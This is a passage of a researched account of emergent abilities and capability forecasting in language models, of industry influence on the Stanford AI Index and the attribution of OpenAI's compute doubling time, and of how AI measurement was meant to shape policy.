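Ganguli and colleagues thought that the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities made large models risky. Scaling laws make investment less risky even though a company can't know which search queries a better model will improve or which programmers it will help. Its revenue comes from many uses, so it can rely on the average. Someone worried about harm can't, because a single dangerous ability might matter more than thousands of harmless ones. Companies therefore have a reason to build large models quickly, but they can't easily foresee what will happen when they release them.

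Ganguli and colleagues supported this with a timeline of models that had between 100 and 530 billion parameters. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea announced similar models in quick succession, and the researchers expected more developers to follow. The timing fits their argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scaling laws. Companies could have copied GPT-3 simply because they had seen that it worked. Ganguli and colleagues also listed prestige and scientific curiosity as motives.

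They also admitted that little was known about the jumps. In their experience, jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare". They asked how often jumps occur, what kinds of tasks show them, and whether any leading indicators exist. Most later research on sudden abilities addresses one of these questions.

### A catalogue of emergent abilities

In June 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) presented the first large collection of examples. It defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a graph of score against training compute, the models perform at about chance until some threshold and then do much better. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

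They listed more than 20 abilities and the scale at which each had appeared. Some of them are:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, helped by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, helped by reasoning in steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
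| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google language models. The largest compute figure in this table is about 28,000 times the smallest, so models do not become capable at any one size. Wei and colleagues also warned that an ability's threshold is not fixed, since better training data or methods could lower it. Some entries mark a point where performance was still weak. GPT-3, for example, is listed for three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, where it got only 8% of additions right.

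Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that its design might be to blame and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, so a forecaster who had taken GPT-3's result as a limit of that design would have been wrong.

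Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring rules were responsible. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual improvement. They measured loss on six BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, since emergence also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer. They also could not predict from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

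### How scoring can create a jump

At the NeurIPS conference in 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the scoring explanation precise. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and that errors in different digits are independent. For an answer with *L* digits,

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^L \qquad \text{expected wrong digits} = L(1-p)$$

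Now take five models of increasing size, each 20 percentage points better per digit than the one before, and give them problems with five-digit answers:

| Model | Each digit right | Expected wrong digits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 30% | 3.5 | 0.24% |
| 3 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls by exactly one at each step, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for the first three models and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. On 100 problems, the second model has a 78% chance of getting none right, so a researcher would probably report that it can't do the task.

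Applying the formula in reverse to GPT-3's addition scores gives a gentler curve. If every answer had three digits, whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The rise is still fast, since the first step only about doubles the model's size, but the ability no longer seems to appear suddenly. These figures are rough because errors in different digits are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged of their own model.

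They tested the idea by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they counted only fully correct answers but added many more problems, even the smallest model beat chance. They also showed that a researcher can create a jump at will. Small image networks improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

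For a wider check, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used BIG-bench and a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. More than 92% of the abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match a target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench scores that use those two rules, since common rules will produce many of the examples whatever the cause. The paper also suggests that some jumps may have been flukes, because researchers could search so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its own figures of 220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 families multiply to 88,000.

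Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that there was no evidence that in larger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper makes the narrower claim that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it leaves open that language models might have real emergent abilities. Outside researchers also had no access to Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM at the time, so they could not rescore those models' answers to the same questions.

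The argument is convincing for arithmetic, but it doesn't make the jump unimportant. Someone who needs a sum needs every digit, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For such users, the strict score is the right one, and usefulness does arrive quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the belief that nobody could have predicted the jump.

### Abilities plotted against loss

The strongest reply was *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against loss instead of model size.

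Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or large ones trained on less. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and two versions of a set of maths word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

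Du and colleagues then checked whether finer scoring would remove the threshold on the two exam benchmarks. They first used the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives each one 25% scores

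$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

The Brier score improved even before the loss reached 2.2, but it was no better than 0.75. The models had stopped being confidently wrong but still couldn't tell which answer was right. Schaeffer and colleagues had used a smoothly improving Brier score as evidence that some of LaMDA's abilities were not emergent. Du's result shows that the score can improve before a model begins to learn the task.

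This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every threshold. The evidence is weaker for the maths problems, where Du and colleagues used only exact matching. A regulator could not use a loss of 2.2 as a general warning level, because losses from different developers are not comparable.

If a developer knows the threshold η for its own data, it can combine it with a scaling law that has a floor *L*<sub>∞</sub> to find the model size at which an ability should appear:

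$$N = N_0 \, (\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A developer can learn the loss threshold η only by training a model that crosses it. Models with loss above the threshold all score at chance, so their scores can't be used to predict where improvement will begin. The method therefore helps a developer that is catching up more than one that is training the most capable model so far.

Smooth loss and real jumps could also have the same cause. Schaeffer and colleagues discussed a hypothesis that language consists of many separate small skills, which larger models have more room to learn. A task that needs several of these skills would become possible only when a model had learned them all, while the average over thousands of skills improved smoothly. They considered the hypothesis very interesting but untested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports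 sudden changes during training in several continuous measures, such as vocabulary and word length. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these changes, but the models were small, and a change in vocabulary is not a new ability.

### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Koyejo and colleagues found that abilities remained hard to forecast even with better scores, so bad scoring was not the only problem. They studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they traced the steps from the probability of the correct answer, which improves predictably with compute, to the final score.

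To forecast a model's score on multiple-choice questions, a researcher has to predict the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. The correct option has 40% of the probability among the four, and the model picks it. A larger model might give the correct option 10% and the wrong ones 12%, 4% and 4%. The correct option is now five times as likely, but its share among the four has dropped to 33%, and the model picks the wrong option that has 12%.

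On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions showed a strong correlation between compute and the raw probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers restricted the comparison to the available options, and switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation. This significantly qualifies the 2023 paper's advice to forecasters that continuous scores were probably better, because a score can improve without a visible jump and still be hard to predict.

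Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, came closest to measuring how often abilities appear suddenly. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Performance on some of the other 28 jumped suddenly, but on others it worsened with larger models, fluctuated or showed no trend, so fewer than 61% of the tasks showed jumps. The scaling curve for an ability also depends partly on how it is tested. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, showed a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

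More recent methods look for progress before a model can complete a task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions by experts or stronger models and measured how well they predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps when it sees them. The researchers combined measures such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top guesses, and gave extra weight to rare or difficult tokens.

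Patel and colleagues used this to rank 18 models from six families on hard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, against 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. This is consistent with Du's finding that loss predicts ability, because Du and colleagues held the training text fixed, while Patel's models came from different developers. Patel and colleagues also used early checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) to forecast accuracy later in a training run. Their error over an 18-fold increase in compute was about half that of existing methods. A developer could in principle make such a forecast after about 6% of a run, early enough to change plans.

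Ganguli and colleagues had suggested that researchers might find warning signs by studying the computations inside a model. Howe did this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction relies on a component that uses information from the previous token. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points, the time when this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction. The warning typically came 975 steps, or about 15% of training, before induction appeared.

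Howe then built an artificial language in which the same component was useful for another reason. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not acquire induction, while a stricter rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This is the clearest example so far of a leading indicator, but it works only for an ability whose mechanism researchers already understand. Nobody understands the mechanism behind, say, skill at planning a cyberattack.

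Even forecasts of loss from very small models need more care than many researchers have taken. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They relied on the finding that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same abilities, but noted that researchers often can't say in advance what those abilities will be.

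### What a regulator could learn in advance

A regulator who accepts the mirage argument could get advance warning fairly easily by asking developers to test a series of smaller models on large sets of problems. Developers would report partial progress, such as how many steps of a task each model completes. A score of zero on only 100 problems would be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The regulator would still have to choose which abilities to test, and would need developers to share the models' answers as well as their scores.

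If the thresholds are real, tests on smaller models are much less reassuring. A regulator would need tests of every larger model before release, and preferably during training, because an ability could appear partway through a run. Developers would have to plan for the chance that they might have to stop a run, and outside testers would need access to unfinished models.

The dispute could also affect who pays for harm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that liability often depends on whether a risk was foreseeable, and argues that the standard should be whether any available and diligent method could have predicted it. If finer scoring would have revealed a dangerous trend in smaller models, a developer that used only all-or-nothing tests would have a weak excuse.

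The evidence up to 2026 favours testing the actual model, whichever side is right about the cause of the jumps. Forecasts work for some tasks under controlled conditions, but most of the studies used models far smaller than the leading ones. Training after the main run adds uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training can bring out hidden abilities, so models trained with similar compute can perform very differently. It therefore estimates the upper range of scores that models reach with a given amount of compute. A regulator concerned with danger would find this estimate more useful than an average, since the worst case may come from someone who fine-tunes a model after its release.

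None of these methods would have led Anthropic to test its models on recidivism. To find abilities that nobody has thought of, Ganguli and colleagues proposed using tools to search across many prompts and having testers try to make a model misbehave.

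## Lab staff in the Stanford AI Index

Outside his work at OpenAI and Anthropic, Jack Clark helped run the AI Index from 2017 to 2024. The Index is a regular Stanford report on AI research, business, policy and technical progress. Companies that build AI employed several members of its steering committee, paid some of its costs and supplied some of its data. One headline finding of the 2019 edition came directly from OpenAI, but the press reported it as Stanford's.

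### Founders, members and sponsors

Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, had the idea for the Index and assembled its steering committee in 2017. The first members included Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. According to the Stanford News article *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, the Index would do for AI what GDP does for the economy. Shoham said that people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data.

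The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford project that publishes occasional reviews of the field. The Index was meant to collect figures more continuously. The study provided seed money, as did Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a news service owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

*People of AI Index*, a page from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists Clark as a founding member, as co-chair from 2019 to 2024, and now as emeritus. The Index's December 2019 edition still lists Shoham as chair and Clark as a member, so Clark probably became co-chair at the very end of that year. There was no 2020 edition, and the next one came out in March 2021 with Clark and Perrault as co-directors.

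The 2018 and 2019 editions list Clark's employer as OpenAI, and the 2022 edition lists Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) lists Clark's only affiliations as two intergovernmental bodies, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. It appeared two months before Anthropic announced its first funding, so readers saw no sign that Clark, one of its directors, had ties to an AI lab.

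Other members had industry ties. Shoham co-founded AI21 Labs, which builds language models. James Manyika came from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm that supplied the Index with survey data on companies' use of AI. He had moved to Google by 2022. Deep Ganguli was at Stanford when he served on the 2021 committee. By February 2022 he was at Anthropic, where he had run the experiments on abilities that appear suddenly.

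The sponsors in 2019 were McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and the consulting firms PwC and Genpact. OpenAI and AI21 Labs each helped pay for a report that had one of their own people on its committee.

Clark has left, but industry still has a role in the leadership. The current co-chairs are Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce's research division. Sha Sajadieh leads the staff.

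### What each edition measured

Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) divides its main measures into volume of activity, or "how much", and technical performance, or "how good". Later editions kept both kinds and added to them:

| Edition | Activity | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Papers, course enrolment, startups, job openings | Image and speech recognition, question answering, theorem proving |
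| 2018 | Patents, downloads of robot software, mentions in parliaments | New language and vision benchmarks, training time |
| 2019 | Hiring by country, conference attendance, papers on ethics | Training time and cost, training compute, commercial translation |
| 2021 | National AI strategies, diversity among researchers | Voice identification, protein folding, logical reasoning |
| 2022 | Laws in 25 countries, prices of robotic arms | Bias, toxicity and truthfulness, training time and cost |

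The 2017 edition reported that the number of active AI startups had grown 14-fold since 2000 and that the number of AI papers published each year had grown ninefold in 20 years. These counts are easy to make, but they show little about what AI systems can do, because a paper counts the same whether it describes a breakthrough or a failure.

In the following edition, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018), in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, combined three counts into an "AI Vibrancy Index". They gave equal weight to the growth of each since 2010:

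$$V_t = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{P_t}{P_{2010}} + \frac{E_t}{E_{2010}} + \frac{I_t}{I_{2010}}\right)$$

Here *P* is the number of AI papers, *E* is enrolment in introductory courses at several American universities, and *I* is venture capital investment in AI startups. Shoham and colleagues pointed out that investment had grown fastest and so largely determined the result. A surge in startup investment would have raised the index even if no AI system had improved. In 2019 the committee introduced a tool that compares countries on 34 indicators and lets users choose the weights themselves.

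The figures for training time and cost came closest to OpenAI's work on efficiency. They show how long it took, or how much it cost, to train an image-recognition network to a fixed standard:

| Edition | What it measured | Change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Fastest training reported in papers | About 1 hour (June 2017) to 4 minutes (November 2018) | 16-fold |
| 2019 | Training time on public cloud computers | About 3 hours (October 2017) to 88 seconds (July 2019) | About 120-fold |
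| 2019 | Training cost on public cloud computers | $2,323 (October 2017) to $12.60 (September 2018) | About 184-fold |
| 2022 | Training time on the MLPerf benchmark | Down 94.4% since 2018 | 18-fold |
| 2022 | Training cost on the MLPerf benchmark | Down 63.6% since 2018 | 2.7-fold |

These rows can't be joined into one trend. The 2019 figures start from a slower system than the 2018 figures because they cover only computers that anyone could rent. The fall to 88 seconds also spans two benchmarks. The earlier systems had to reach 93% top-5 accuracy, while the 88-second result came from a benchmark that used top-1 accuracy. This change appears in a note under the graph but not on the highlights page.

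In the 2022 figures, training time fell much more than training cost, as one would expect if developers were spreading the work over more chips, which saves time but not computation. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* presents the result under a heading about AI becoming more affordable. That was true of a fixed task, but the cost of the largest training runs was rising, as Lohn and Musser had calculated two months earlier.

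### Benchmarks that wore out

The Index's editors repeatedly had to replace benchmarks because AI systems had become too good at them. The annual ImageNet competition ended in 2017, which left no hidden test set for comparing new systems. Shoham and colleagues switched to scores researchers had reported on a public set of images, and warned that progress becomes harder to track when a competition closes.

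Language benchmarks became outdated even faster. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, came out in May 2018, and by June 2019 systems had passed the score of non-expert humans. Its creators released a harder version, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. Within five months a Google model scored 88.9 on it, just short of the human score of 89.8. By the 2022 edition, AI systems exceeded the human level by 1% to 5% on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, a reading test. On a harder test, which involved choosing the most likely explanation for a situation, people's lead had shrunk from 9 percentage points in 2019 to 1 in 2021.

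Clark told VentureBeat in 2021 that "we're running out of tests as fast as we can build them". Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University developed GLUE and SuperGLUE, had told the Index's editors much the same in 2019. He added that nobody had solved language understanding in any satisfying way and that researchers could see clear weaknesses in the systems but had no fair way to quantify them.

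The human baseline was also shaky. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) notes in a footnote that the human performance on its ImageNet graph is that of a single person labelling images.

The available benchmarks were biased toward tasks on which AI was making progress. Perrault and colleagues observed that many measures exist because developers can build systems that at least partly solve the task, and they asked how anyone could measure the areas where AI was making no progress. They included one such case, the Omniglot challenge, which tests whether a system can learn new written characters from very few examples. Over three years, researchers had made notable progress on one of its five tasks and less on the other four. But Omniglot had no official leaderboard, and its creator doubted that a single number could capture it. A report that relies on leaderboards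 will tend to miss such tasks and make progress look more even than it is.

### The 2019 measurement workshop

On 30 October 2019 the Index held a workshop at Stanford for more than 150 experts from universities, companies, governments and non-profit groups. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, summarised over 40 talks and drew six problems from them:

1. How to define AI, since the definition affects every count of papers, jobs or investment.
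2. What contributes to AI progress, and how to measure it.
3. How to use data on publications to study AI and its effects.
4. How to measure the effect on the economy, especially on jobs.
5. How to measure the effect on society, including on human rights.
6. How to measure the risks of AI systems already in use.

The second problem is that benchmarks wear out. Mishra and colleagues noted that researchers abandon easy tests for harder ones, which makes long-term progress hard to track. They also warned that working on a single dataset can lead people to overstate progress, because a system may learn the quirks of the test.

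Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, argued that claims of human-level performance were always claims about scores on narrow tests, and that researchers should build more tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. He gave the example of completing the sentence "Father Chrostmas is also known as". A person would see past the misspelling and answer "Santa Claus", but a language system of the time might well fail.

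Other speakers questioned what people choose to measure. The economist Susan Athey said researchers need short-term measures because they can't wait ten years for results, but that improving a short-term measure can make the long-term outcome worse. Rachel Thomas said metrics tend to capture what is easy to measure instead of real impact. Dewey Murdick and Michael Page of CSET, the Georgetown policy group, advised researchers to tie each measure to a policy question so that readers would know why it mattered and how to interpret it.

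The workshop likely influenced the Index in at least one way. Lars Kotthoff of the University of Wyoming presented a way to work out how much individual publications had contributed to progress on a task. The 2021 edition included a new analysis that credited individual systems with their share of a group's performance on two kinds of logical reasoning problem, and Kotthoff received thanks in it for his help with one of them.

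### How OpenAI's doubling time became Stanford's

Training compute has no maximum, so a graph of it can cover decades without the breaks that affect benchmarks. Clark was on the committee when OpenAI published its compute analysis in May 2018, but the technical section of that December's Index had no compute graph. In November 2019 Clark and three OpenAI colleagues extended the analysis back to 1959. The 2019 Index, published a month later by Perrault and colleagues, included OpenAI's results for both the original period and the earlier one.

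The AI Index committee wrote on its highlights page that compute had doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months since, without naming a source. Sixty pages later, in the chapter on technical performance, it credited OpenAI, linked to OpenAI's blog and summarised the lab's two methods of estimating compute. Anyone who read only the highlights would have taken the figure for Stanford's own.

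The highlight also made the trend look current by stating in December 2019 that compute "has been doubling" every 3.4 months, although the newest systems on OpenAI's original graph dated from late 2017. The introduction promised rigorously vetted data, but the page on compute mentions no check of OpenAI's estimates.

The press then repeated the figure as a result of the Stanford study:

- On 18 December, ADTmag's *2019 AI Index Report Offers Comprehensive Look at State of AI Worldwide* (2019), an article on a trade site for programmers, quoted it among the study's findings.
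- Five days later came Security Solutions Today's *Stanford University Finds That AI Is Outpacing Moore’s Law* (2019). The article named OpenAI as one of six partners in the report, but attributed the finding to Stanford. Mind Matters, a site about artificial and human intelligence, credits the same headline to Cliff Saran of *Computer Weekly*.
- MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2019 AI Report Tracks Profound Growth* also quoted the figure from the report. Brynjolfsson had been the initiative's director when he helped to start the Index.

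The OECD's AI website carried a copy of the introduction to the *AI Index 2019 Report*, including the same unattributed sentences, so an estimate by a company's researchers appeared there under Stanford's name.

In March 2020, the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger wrote on his blog that "AI performance" had been doubling every 3.4 months and had advanced more than 300,000-fold. These figures described growth in the compute that went into AI systems, but he presented them as growth in what the systems could do. Garfinkel had argued a year earlier that the growth in compute could even be a reason for pessimism about progress. Naming OpenAI in the highlight would have fixed the attribution, but preventing readers from confusing compute with performance would have taken the kind of explanation that Murdick and Page had recommended at the workshop seven weeks before.

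### From counting ethics papers to measuring bias

The Index followed AI ethics for several years before it reported how biased AI systems were. In 2019 Perrault and colleagues counted papers with ethics-related words in their titles and listed the topics that came up most often in statements of ethical principles. The ethics chapter of the 2021 edition again counted papers, along with news coverage. One of the edition's nine main takeaways was that the field lacked benchmarks for relating public debate about AI to the technology's development.

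Clark told VentureBeat that he wanted researchers to run the same set of tests on every system. Until they did, he said, discussion of bias would stay vague, and people who wanted to pretend that these problems didn't exist could do so more easily.

The 2022 edition had a new chapter by Helen Ngo of Cohere, a company that builds language models, and Ellie Sakhaee of Microsoft. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo and Sakhaee, 2022) gathered results on how often language models produce toxic text, repeat stereotypes or make false statements. In one toxicity test, a model is given the beginning of a passage and writes several continuations, which an automatic tool from a Google company scores. A model with 280 billion parameters showed 29% more toxicity on such prompts than one with 117 million.

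The training text also affected toxicity. Models trained on web pages were far less toxic when developers had first filtered out toxic content. A model trained on e-books was surprisingly toxic, perhaps because the books included many explicit romance novels.

Ngo and Sakhaee attribute the new chapter to the harm that AI systems were already doing and to measures that researchers had begun to adopt. Readers had also asked for better data on diversity and ethics, which was one of the main areas for improvement in a 2020 survey of more than 140 people in government, industry and universities. The chapter could also be read as a response to the previous year's complaint, since the timing fits and Clark is among the credited contributors, but Ngo and Sakhaee do not give that as a reason.

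The 2021 takeaway overstated the lack of benchmarks. Several tests in the new chapter dated from 2019 or 2020, including the toxicity test and two tests of stereotyping. But TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model's answers are true, was new. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2022 AI Index* (2022), an article about the chapter, most models scored about 25% when the test came out in September 2021, and one reached 43% that December.

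Ngo and Sakhaee warned that most of their metrics measured bias within a model, which may not match the harm the model does in use. Tests of how a particular product treats particular groups measure that harm better. Companies may run such tests widely in private, but they have less reason to publish the results because doing so earns them no leaderboard ranking.

### How much influence industry members had

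Lab staff helped to run the Index, wrote parts of it and produced some of the research it reported. The 2022 edition credits Clark as a contributor to all five chapters, more than any other member of the steering committee. The ethics chapter cites a study that Clark had written with Miles Brundage and other OpenAI researchers on biases in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. It also cites a technical paper that Shoham had co-written on AI21's language model.

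None of this shows who chose which metrics. The credits cover data, analysis, advice and commentary without distinguishing between them, and the published editions do not record who proposed the compute graph. Clark is the obvious candidate because he worked on both the OpenAI addendum and the Index, but that is an inference. The 2018 edition did not include the graph, which is weak evidence that OpenAI could not place its results in the Index at will.

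Reader demand is another explanation for the growing attention to technical performance. Respondents to the 2020 survey had also asked for improvements there, and the editors expanded the chapter in response. In 2018 the committee printed criticism from outside experts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, called shipments of industrial robots a poor measure of AI because most of them contained little or no AI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales asked for data on military uses. Three years later the Index still had nothing on fully autonomous weapons, which Clark attributed to a lack of data.

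The Index's industry members did not keep out all findings that could reflect badly on their employers. The 2021 edition reported that companies considered AI ethics less important than researchers and civil society did. The 2022 edition reported that larger language models could be more toxic, at a time when Clark's and Shoham's companies were both building them. It also reported that CLIP misclassified images of Black people as nonhuman at more than twice the rate for any other race.

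It is more plausible that companies influenced the report less deliberately, through the data they chose to collect and publish. The committee could print only numbers that somebody had collected, and companies collected many of them. LinkedIn supplied data on hiring, McKinsey on companies' use of AI, and a startup called Intento on the quality of commercial translation. Developers also decided which benchmark scores to publish. The report would therefore have favoured what companies were willing to measure and disclose even if the committee had consisted entirely of academics.

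The best argument for including lab staff is that companies were doing much of the relevant work. In 2019, 65% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry. By 2021, the best systems on nine of the Index's ten benchmarks had used extra training data, which favored companies with huge datasets. Someone who had watched a large model being trained would be better at judging whether a new score meant much.

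Others could have tracked technical progress without lab staff. The main benchmarks in the 2018 edition came from published papers and public leaderboards, and EFF had already compiled similar scores in 2017. OpenAI had published its compute estimates on its blog. Outsiders lacked unpublished information about training runs, but a company can provide that without a seat on the committee. LinkedIn and the publisher Elsevier both supplied data to the Index without having an employee on the committee that decided how to use it.

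## How measurement was meant to change policy

Press coverage of the AI Index brought OpenAI's doubling time to many new readers, but officials couldn't learn from a doubling time what to do. The researchers' rough idea was that they would publish measurements, officials would see how fast AI was moving, and governments would then hire experts, pay for research and act before problems arrived. They never set this out in one place, but parts of it appear in testimony, blog posts, an interview and a book chapter from 2016 to 2023.

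One of the lab researchers' requests was for publicly funded computing for academics. OpenAI moved towards this position over several years, and the US government later created something similar.

### From a number to a decision

The idea predates the compute graph. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, his testimony for a 2016 Senate hearing, Brockman argued that objective measures help the government and the public tell real progress from hype. He reminded the senators that advanced AI had seemed imminent for decades. Researchers tend to concentrate on one area, so he wanted the government to monitor the whole field. He also suggested regular meetings where officials would explain what they needed to know, so that companies could collect "the telemetry needed to calibrate policy responses".

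In April 2018 Clark put more weight on who did the measuring. He argued that if more people in government measured AI, more of them would understand it and could write good policy. He proposed making the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the main agency measuring AI for the government. He also raised the possibility of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. He told the subcommittee that he and the other witnesses meant well, but that the surest way to understand a subject correctly was to learn about it yourself.

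Two months later, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman added an international step. Each government that measured AI would employ people with a reason to talk to their counterparts abroad, at first about making their measurements comparable and later about global standards. He thought this was the most practical way to start international coordination.

Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that OpenAI wrote its blog posts for a broad audience, including every kind of decision-maker, and that staff then took the results "the last mile" to Congress. He imagined a set of five or ten documents, each two to four pages long, for someone who knew nothing about AI.

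The weak point is the step from understanding the pace of AI progress to acting on it. Hernandez had a useful tool for this, which he called a decision boundary. People ask how likely an event would have to be for them to act differently, instead of arguing about how likely it is. If everyone would take a precaution at a 1% chance, a group whose estimates range from 5% to 20% can take it without settling the disagreement. He also liked triggers chosen in advance. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, had decided to start working on AI policy once a program beat people at Go. But neither of OpenAI's posts named a growth rate at which governments should take a particular action.

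In *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) argued that most governments were losing their ability to understand AI just as its use was spreading. He described how AI researchers informally regulate themselves through metrics, and recommended that policymakers build infrastructure for monitoring AI publications. Governments could then use the measurements to steer companies and universities, a much larger role for measurement than keeping governments informed. His argument is close to the case for state monitoring that he and Jess Whittlestone had made in 2021. The publisher's web page for the chapter recorded roughly 500 views by May 2025, which doesn't count readers of the printed book.

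### Warning, shared facts, budgets and credibility

The researchers had several aims in publishing the same numbers, one of which was to warn people. OpenAI ended its compute analysis by urging policymakers to "get out ahead of these trends". At the June 2018 hearing, Brockman compared the 300,000-fold increase to extending a phone battery's life from one day to 800 years. After five more years of growth, he said, the battery would last 100 million years.

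The arithmetic is right, since 300,000 days is about 820 years and five more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply that by 100,000. But the analogy is misleading because it compares a benefit to a phone's owner with a cost to a developer. A closer comparison would have been a phone that used 300,000 times as much electricity, which would have prompted the question Garfinkel asked later that year about what developers had gained from the extra compute.

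Clark made the case more carefully in June 2019 to the House science committee. Two of its subcommittees had already heard Brockman. Clark said that AI might progress faster than people expect, because people are bad at imagining a 300,000-fold increase. He added that the weaknesses of AI systems could grow along with the compute, so a failure that did little harm in a small system might do much more in a large one.

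Hernandez cared more about giving people shared facts. In his account, one group talked about what AI might do in the future and another about what it could do now, and a non-expert had no good way to judge between them. A trend line measures the present and can be extended into the future, so both groups could use it without having to agree on a conclusion. He thought most people would find a trend line easier to accept than a forecast from a panel of skilled forecasters. He told Koehler that the compute measurement belonged somewhere in people's arguments about future progress, but that it was "not really clear" where. He saw it as only a modest reason to expect faster progress.

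Measurement was meant both to warn people and to give those who disagreed a shared set of facts, and these aims can conflict. A warning works best with a startling number and few qualifications, but people who disagree can share a fact only if they know its limits. In his spoken testimony, Brockman described a "tsunami of compute".

Better budgets were another aim, and OpenAI had offered its efficiency records to policymakers partly as a guide to costs.

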